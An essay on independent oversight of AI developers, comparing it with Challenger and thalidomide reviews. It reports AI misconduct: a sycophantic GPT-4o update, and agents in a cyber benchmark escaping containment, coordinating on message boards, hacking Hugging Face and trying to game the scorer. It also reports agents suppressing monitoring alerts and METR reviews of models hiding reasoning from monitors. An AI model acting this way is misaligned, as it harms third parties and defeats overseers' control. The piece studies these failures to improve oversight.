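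That modest progress on who controls a checker's pay took more than three years. A month before the panel reported, part of the fuselage blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. This was a manufacturing failure, so it is little evidence of whether design approval has improved. In September 2025, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some certificates for individual aircraft, in alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. This makes it possible to compare how many defects each side finds on similar aircraft. An AI regulator could use the same arrangement if it ever delegated checks to developers.

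### Why accident reports exaggerate how clear the warnings were

All these inquiries began with a disaster, so they can't show how often similar checks succeed. They have the same problem as the NTSB's sample of airline accidents, which left out all the flights on which a first officer had corrected the captain.

Knowing the outcome also makes a warning look clearer than it did at the time. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who had read how a historical conflict ended rated that ending as more likely than people who hadn't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Hardy testified that the argument over the O-rings was much like discussions before many earlier flights. Suppose engineers object seriously before 20 of 100 launches, and two of those 20 end in disaster. An inquiry will find an ignored warning before each disaster, but only one in ten such warnings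 is followed by one. A manager who launches anyway is still making a mistake, because a 10% risk of killing the crew is a strong reason to wait for warmer weather, but the mistake is less obvious than it seems in the inquiry.

Investigators' explanations can also become more settled than the evidence justifies. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's interpretation has dominated later discussion of Challenger. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead that managers had largely followed the rules, and that engineers and managers had together come to accept O-ring damage as normal over successive flights. If the Commission is right, protecting dissenters should do the most good, but if Vaughan is right, a company also needs an outside reviewer who hasn't gradually got used to the problem. A company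 can adopt both remedies.

The inquiries' own independence varied too. Hugh Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, notes that the Nimrod Review had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence premises and borrowed some of its staff from the ministry. He considers its independence beyond doubt because it was so critical and named the people responsible. This is fair evidence that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, was independent, but harsh findings would be a bad general test of independence, since an honest reviewer sometimes has to report that a company did nothing wrong.

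### A check that worked

Successful checks rarely lead to an inquiry, because there is no accident to investigate. The American review of thalidomide is an exception. Linda Bren describes it in a 2001 profile for *FDA Consumer*, the magazine of the US Food and Drug Administration.

In September 1960, the US Food and Drug Administration assigned an application to sell thalidomide as a sedative to Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer. The drug was already popular in Europe, and the American manufacturer, Merrell, expected quick approval. Kelsey thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, although the company repeatedly pressed her and complained to her superiors. After reading a report of nerve damage in British patients, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe during pregnancy. In November 1961, doctors in Germany linked the drug to severe birth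 defects, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March. Thalidomide harmed thousands of children in other countries.

Kelsey didn't work for Merrell, she examined the company's data herself, and Merrell couldn't sell the drug until the agency was satisfied. Her first objections had nothing to do with birth defects, so luck played a part. But because Merrell had to show that the drug was safe, Kelsey could hold up approval without proving that it was dangerous, an advantage that Thiokol's engineers didn't have.

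The same power can do harm when a reviewer is wrong, and those mistakes are even harder to find in the records because accident reports don't include patients who die waiting for a useful drug.

Kelsey's check also had a gap, because the law let Merrell distribute thalidomide for research without approval. The company sent more than two million tablets to over 1,000 American doctors. At least 17 children in the United States were born with defects linked to the drug. An AI developer that requires an independent check only before a public launch leaves a similar gap for models it gives to selected customers or its own staff.

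## AI releases and changes that went wrong after internal approval

AI failures rarely get an official inquiry like those into the Challenger and Nimrod accidents. Most of what outsiders know comes from the developer that made the mistake, which chooses what to disclose and seldom names the person who approved the decision. Some of these accounts are still detailed enough to reconstruct what staff knew and when they could have stopped the release or change.

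### An update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when that was bad for them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

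The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Before the launch, staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and personality, along with safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experienced employees also spent time talking to the model, and a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company had discussed that risk for a while, but no test in the release process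 measured it.

OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update and later described this as "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI doesn't name the person or group that decided. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. Staff edited the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday began a rollback to the old version that took about 24 hours.

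Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and the A/B test over the expert testers. The A/B test was a poor check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new training reward used. A model that had learned to flatter people for good ratings would also get good ratings in the test, so the expert testers were probably OpenAI's most independent check.

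The testers' warning was vague, though. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine. A reviewer from outside the product team could have asked the testers for examples and spent two days looking for more. Waiting would have done little harm, since the old version was still working.

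OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good and the only evidence of a problem is staff members' impressions. The promise gives testers' doubts more weight but does not let testers block a launch themselves.

Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes a more serious allegation about the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The plaintiff claims CEO Sam Altman personally overruled the safety team and compressed months of safety testing into a week. If that is true, the approver had been warned, and only a binding check would have made a difference.

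### Three changes to Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies to users publicly on X, so its mistakes are unusually visible. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

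On May 14, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had bypassed its review process and changed the prompt to make Grok give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. It also said it would publish Grok's prompts and have a team monitor its answers around the clock.

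Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic remarks. This time, xAI blamed an update to code between the language model and the public bot. The company said the update was active for 16 hours and contained outdated code that made Grok echo users' extremist posts.

The new rules fitted the May incident well. If software blocks every prompt edit that lacks a second person's approval, an employee can't skip the review by accident and will find it much harder to skip on purpose. But a rule about prompt edits may not cover a change elsewhere that has the same effect. Outsiders who read the published prompt also can't tell whether other code adds to it or alters it. To catch the July failure before users did, someone would have had to test the complete bot after the code change, using hostile posts like those it would receive on X.

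### The tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. As usual in such tests, staff had switched off some safeguards and relied on an isolated environment to contain the agents. According to OpenAI's technical report, most of the activity came from a research model that the company never intended to release, so a check that applied only to releases would not have covered that model.

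OpenAI's staff had at least three earlier warnings:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised without permission, and saw agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board of this kind. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.
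- On July 5, after an internal service had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The security team fixed the weaknesses it had found and rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

Agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. So different people had seen different parts of the problem over about six weeks.

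The restart on July 7 was probably the best opportunity for an independent check. The security team had repaired a technical fault, but someone also needed to ask why the agents had attacked the service and whether they would try again. A reviewer would have needed both the May observations and the June alert to answer those questions, so the company would have had to collect them in one place. A reviewer who saw only the July repairs might well have approved the restart too.

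It is also unclear who had the authority to refuse. OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who can pause an activity and who can approve resuming it. Staff may have been unsure about this in June and July. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response, but it doesn't say how many other alerts its on-call staff were handling at the time.

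The test itself should have been reviewed before it started. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. A test of future models needs tasks that current ones can't do, so removing all 198 wouldn't have been sensible. But a reviewer could have seen from past results that many agents would get stuck, and asked what a very persistent agent would do next.

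OpenAI had monitored agents' reasoning mainly when staff used the agents for coding, and much less in research tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but the company improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so a new kind of misbehaviour would be a fairer test.

### What METR could examine

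OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the attack. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The researchers and OpenAI had agreed to limit the investigation to what the agents did and why, so it didn't cover the safeguards, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. METR also didn't check the claims in the company's technical report. The public account of who saw which warning therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI. The company says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated its key findings, but OpenAI had hired CrowdStrike.

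Even within these limits, METR reached a different view from OpenAI of what drove the attack. OpenAI names agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents from trying to manipulate a scorer.

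The researchers' access to evidence also changed what they found. For their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out how incomplete this set was, the company invited them back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. They then significantly expanded and revised their report.

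The three investigators had far too much text to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the attacking agent's point of view uncritically, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. Both weaknesses would be expected from the earlier evidence on dependence.

METR also depends on good relationships with AI companies. For this study, it used free computing credits worth about $400,000, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. The researchers write that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but it is much like the pressure the auditors in Gujarat faced.

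The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. In this case, the researchers couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the attack.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing.

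The kind of verification that nuclear plants use is well suited to catching a misconfigured test. Before a run starts, a second engineer could try to reach an outside system from inside the test environment, without relying on the first engineer's settings. This takes little time and requires no judgement about the model.

Three rival companies had similar failures within months of each other. Their staff move in the same circles and may share assumptions about how well a test environment can contain a capable model. A reviewer from a competing AI company could therefore have overlooked the same danger, so at least one reviewer should probably come from another field, such as network security.

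### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Government investigators can demand documents that a company wouldn't volunteer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, did so in September, and the state sued on November 16.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept testing dangerous models despite evidence that its safeguards couldn't contain them. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give investigators details of all the incidents. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from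 speaking up about safety.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has found. In a statement to the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), he pointed to the published reports and stronger safeguards, and said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the state. The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* notes that no court has tested the allegations. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reports that Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter a few days later. There was apparently no ruling by the end of November.

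The lawsuit is not fully independent evidence about the missed warnings, because the state draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The two sides also give different accounts of how OpenAI found out. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's report says an internal alert on July 19 led its staff to the connection the next day, although Hugging Face had publicly announced the break-in on July 16.

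The claim that the attack was foreseeable is partly convincing. After the events of May and June, OpenAI had good reason to expect that agents would reach the internet again, but few people would have predicted that hundreds of them would organise an attack on another company. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of its kind.

NPR reports that the figure of 80 is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly. It is hard to interpret without details, since it could include both serious intrusions and brief lapses. But if it is roughly right, the published cases are only a small part of the record.

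According to the Associated Press, Bonta also says that OpenAI itself reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. An approver who relies on a monitor therefore needs someone to confirm that it is running, using a method the agents can't alter.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

Internal review can also work. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its planned release because it had done badly in alignment tests.

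The contrast with GPT-4o is encouraging. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test for the behaviour that caused the trouble, and it gave good user ratings more weight than vague doubts. In September 2026, its staff had measured the relevant behaviour, and the company acted on an unfavourable result despite a planned launch.

This is good evidence that a company can stop its own release, but weaker evidence that it usually will. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face attack and was under investigation by several states, so another incident would have been extremely damaging. The company could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The decision would be harder for a company that was losing customers to a rival's better model and had nothing else to offer.

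Who made the decision also matters. If the people who ran the tests could block the release, the tests were a binding check. If executives considered the results and chose to wait, the ordinary sign-off worked, but another executive could choose differently with the same results.

### Which check fits which failure

The table sorts the cases by what a checker would have needed to examine. The last column is a judgement, made in hindsight, about what could have helped.

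| Case | What went wrong | What to examine | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No test measured sycophancy, and users' ratings outweighed testers' doubts | Evidence and reasoning | A reviewer from outside the product team follows up the testers' doubts before seeing the A/B results |
| Grok, February and May 2025 | Someone changed the instructions without a proper review | Compliance with procedure | Software blocks any edit that a second person hasn't approved |
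| Grok, July 2025 | A code update changed how the bot behaved | Whether the running system is the approved one | Someone tests the complete bot after each code change |
| OpenAI's tests, July 2026 | Tests resumed although earlier warnings hadn't reached the right people | Evidence and reasoning | Someone outside the testing and security teams reviews all earlier alerts and must approve the restart |
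| Anthropic's tests, disclosed July 2026 | Misconfigured tests let models breach real organisations | Whether the running system is the approved one | A second engineer tries to reach the outside world from inside the environment |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model failed alignment tests, and OpenAI withheld it | Evidence | The internal tests did catch it |

Only the first two Grok incidents clearly involved someone bypassing approval. A compliance reviewer would probably have found nothing wrong with the GPT-4o launch, because OpenAI had run its usual tests and then made a bad decision. There may be more breaches of procedure than the table shows. California alleges some at OpenAI, and Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims OpenAI broke its own safety commitments when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex.

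In most of these cases, a closer look at the evidence or the running system would have helped more than approval from another senior person. But these are also the cases that outsiders were most likely to hear about. Users noticed that ChatGPT flattered them and that Grok praised Hitler, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in. If a company underestimates a model's ability to help with biological weapons, outsiders may never notice, so such errors could be common without appearing in any list. The Decoder reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, but these too are only the known incidents.

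Like the accident records, this list leaves out sound decisions. Developers could fill this gap by publishing a few numbers about their reviews. Suppose a company considers 300 high-stakes changes in a year. Staff object to 30 of them, and the company goes ahead with 20 of those anyway and later reverses six. It also makes the 270 changes that nobody objected to and later reverses five. Changes made over an objection would have failed 30% of the time, compared with about 2% for the rest. That would be a strong reason to let an objection stop a change until someone independent has looked into it. If the two rates were about the same, the company would do better to find reviewers who notice more.

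## Outside reviews of AI developers so far

AI developers don't appear to publish figures like these, so outsiders can judge a company's safety decisions only if it lets them examine its evidence. METR has probably had the most access. It began reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments in 2025. By November 2026, it had six people working inside Anthropic and an agreement to study OpenAI's largest training run.

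### METR's first review of Anthropic

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a trial report on sabotage risk, meaning the risk that a model acts on its own in harmful ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR, as practice for rules it might adopt later. The report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which customers were already using, so no release depended on METR's review.

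METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes ten weeks of work. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft report, samples of data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence it had used to rule out a higher danger level for Opus 4. The team also received a draft of the internal review early on, and a few METR staff had commented informally on earlier versions of the report. Because METR read Anthropic's argument and another reviewer's criticism of it before forming its opinion, it was more likely to miss whatever they had missed.

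METR then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen them and so couldn't simply repeat them. This is a good method, but METR had managed to interview only one employee by the time it published, so the lack of any substantial inconsistency is weak evidence that the answers were accurate.

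The list still led to the review's most useful result, which concerned training pressure that can teach a model to hide its reasoning from monitors. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. It checked again only because METR asked for details, and its staff then found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic revised parts of its report as a result.

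An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the published version lists three and nine. METR defines a significant issue as one that creates real uncertainty about a claim without changing the report's main conclusion. The drop in these totals is only a rough measure of how much Anthropic corrected, since some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others in conversation.

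Two of the three significant issues concerned what a model can hide. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably conceal its reasoning during complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a bad goal might not be complex, because training could teach a model never to write the goal down. A model might also learn to recognise a test without reasoning about it in words. The third issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. Either might be easy if the company took no precautions.

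METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that gets weaker as models get stronger. METR also had to take some evidence on trust, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. Anthropic could review METR's text before publication, under an informal understanding that it would check only for confidential information, and it made no changes.

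### Two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It published one review of the original report and another of a revised version, and recommended that readers use the first. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see what the company wrote before an outsider criticised it.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main objection was that the alignment tests might be less sensitive than Anthropic believed, because the model could have recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests hadn't caught, and suspected there was more. It added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

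METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field, but METR found that the report didn't adequately support this. Part of the evidence was a survey of employees who used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

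In the terms of the audit experiments, the missing answer was a mechanical error and relying on the survey was a conceptual one. Sample size matters a great deal in a survey like this. If ten employees answer and none of them says that the model could replace a researcher, the result is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as a quarter of all such employees thinking that it could.

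METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could do all the research itself. This objection looks well founded, given what METR found at the company six months later.

Anthropic planned to change its risk report, but METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found the support for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. METR agreed because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations.

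Both reviews of Opus 4.6 relied partly on evidence that nobody had on the day of release. If Anthropic had needed METR's agreement to release the model, METR might well have refused based on the evidence in the report. As far as anyone knows, the model was safe to release, so the refusal would have been a false alarm. The delay might have been short, though, because METR could have run its own evaluations before the launch and Anthropic could have repeated the survey with better questions.

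### A study that Anthropic redacted heavily

From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and called its access to internal data unprecedented. The data covered unreleased models, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three that finished training between July and October. Outsiders usually can't test such models, even though a company may already be using them for important work.

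METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had warned in May that answers to such questions are hard to calibrate.

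Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to speed up their own progress. The second reason is serious, because a report meant to warn people about fast progress could accelerate it.

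METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material. In its statement on the redactions (reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*), METR said the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's researchers disagreed about some of it. A second organisation with the same access could have shown how much the estimate depended on who made it.

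Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". In its formal review, METR called this only plausible. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it had met such a threshold, but outsiders can't tell whether METR's work influenced the announcement.

### When Anthropic has to ask for a review

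Most outside reviews of Anthropic have been voluntary. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires a review only if a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust had not used this power by the time of the August 2026 report, which Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

The rule on redactions makes sense, because a reviewer with the full text can partly make up for what the public can't read. The rule also gives Anthropic a reason to publish more. But "significant" is open to interpretation, and the company decides what to redact.

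Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days. They get the report only after the two executives who approve it have decided, so their comments could arrive a month or more too late to affect that decision, though they could influence the next one. Public reviews take longer. METR published its two reviews of the August report on October 20 and November 5, at least seven and nine weeks after the report, although Anthropic may have received the comments earlier.

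The separate yearly review covers only procedure. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published the February report on time and sent it to the right people, but would not be responsible for judging whether the staff survey supported the conclusion.

### Testing OpenAI's models and monitors

OpenAI has used outside testers for years. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described their job as confirming claims about a model's abilities and safeguards, or adding to the evidence for those claims.

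In June 2026, METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. It had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026). METR warns at the start of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. A security team would be a better choice, because a communications team has an interest in how the company looks. Even if the team changed nothing, METR's staff knew it would read their draft, which may have affected what they wrote.

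Tests of a new model before its launch miss what companies do with models internally. To address this gap, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed four developers over a period instead of a single model. METR asked whether the developers' internal agents had the means, the motive and the opportunity to start running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release is planned. Around the same time, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new weaknesses.

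METR and Redwood Research did similar work at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11, 2026. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organisation sent one researcher. The two researchers could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they used company devices that stayed in the building.

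Outside researchers who reviewed OpenAI found weaknesses in the monitoring system and gave the company a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary more than two months after their visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose what it had redacted, a stricter arrangement than in some of their earlier work.

A company has good security reasons not to publish a guide to evading its monitors, but it can still disclose that it removed something. METR and Redwood said they expected more openness in future.

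OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes. Even so, this review is the clearest example so far of an outside review improving a developer's safeguards. OpenAI and METR have since reached a preliminary agreement on another assessment of the monitors, which would be a good opportunity to repeat the attacks that worked.

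### Two pledges and five conditions

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors who work inside the company, and to give them the access of an employee. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that asks companies to accept at least five conditions:

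- Evaluators keep full editorial control. No AI developer owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, subject only to narrow redactions within a time limit. They can also speak to the company's board without a filter.
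- The company doesn't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators have funding that would survive such findings.
- Evaluators get the access of senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The first and fourth conditions address the incentives that corrupted pollution auditors in Gujarat. The letter's requests don't include the random assignment that protected auditors there, so a company could still choose the evaluators it expects to be most lenient. They also don't include power to stop a release.

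Several signatories work for organisations that offer these evaluations, including METR, Transluce and SecureBio, so they stand to benefit when companies hire or invite evaluators. But they also have direct experience of what companies refuse to show them.

### METR inside Anthropic

Negotiations over publication were difficult. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

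Anthropic announced the terms of METR's review in mid-October. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

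According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays TechCrunch, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with alignment colleagues. This may matter more than the laptops, because METR's first review depended on finding volunteers to interview, whereas someone who works in the building can ask questions informally.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic plans three tiers:

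- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.
- Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic may redact the text.
- METR is in the third tier, with access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second.

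Anthropic is also working on an arrangement with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and has held talks with Hugging Face. It says it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the current review. For now, SecureBio can't publish without permission, even though it is reviewing the most sensitive part of the report, where the public can safely read the least.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is too generous to Anthropic, because bank inspectors work for the government and a bank can't dismiss them. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people can't audit a leading AI developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents.

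Krell is right that six people can't read everything, but they could do useful work if they focused on the highest-stakes decisions and ignored most of the rest. In the earlier hypothetical example of graded decisions, about three full-time reviewers could check a year's releases, training runs and safeguard changes.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September. Each organisation has a defined job:

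- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including problems that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development.
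- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

METR's agreement gives it the most freedom. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen run. It can also sample versions of the model from different stages of training and see records of what the monitors flagged.

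Apollo Research had already argued that outsiders should assess training runs as well as finished models. A finished model may hide its intentions during tests, but assessors could study earlier versions to see how those intentions developed, and company records to see how staff responded to warning signs. The agreement gives Apollo some of what it wanted, including selected versions from training and records of how OpenAI intervened.

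Apollo will publish two reports, which will also list the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information is the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for something to be removed just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

The rule on conversations with staff is more restrictive. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule guards against publishing office rumours, but it also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish testimony without a written record to support it.

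Goodfire's independence looks weakest. Its main readers are the people whose models it studies, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but the offer suggests that it is not fully at arm's length from OpenAI, its client.

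### How far OpenAI fell short of its pledge

Critics say these terms are much narrower than the employee-level access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. None has access to Slack, the employees' internal messaging system.

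OpenAI must also approve the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a serious concern is quite likely to be someone OpenAI hasn't approved, and would probably hesitate to come forward if Apollo had to tell OpenAI first.

Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak is in a dispute with OpenAI, so he isn't neutral, but he knows better than most outsiders what investigators need. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations good choices, but he also thinks the agreements don't fulfil Altman's promise.

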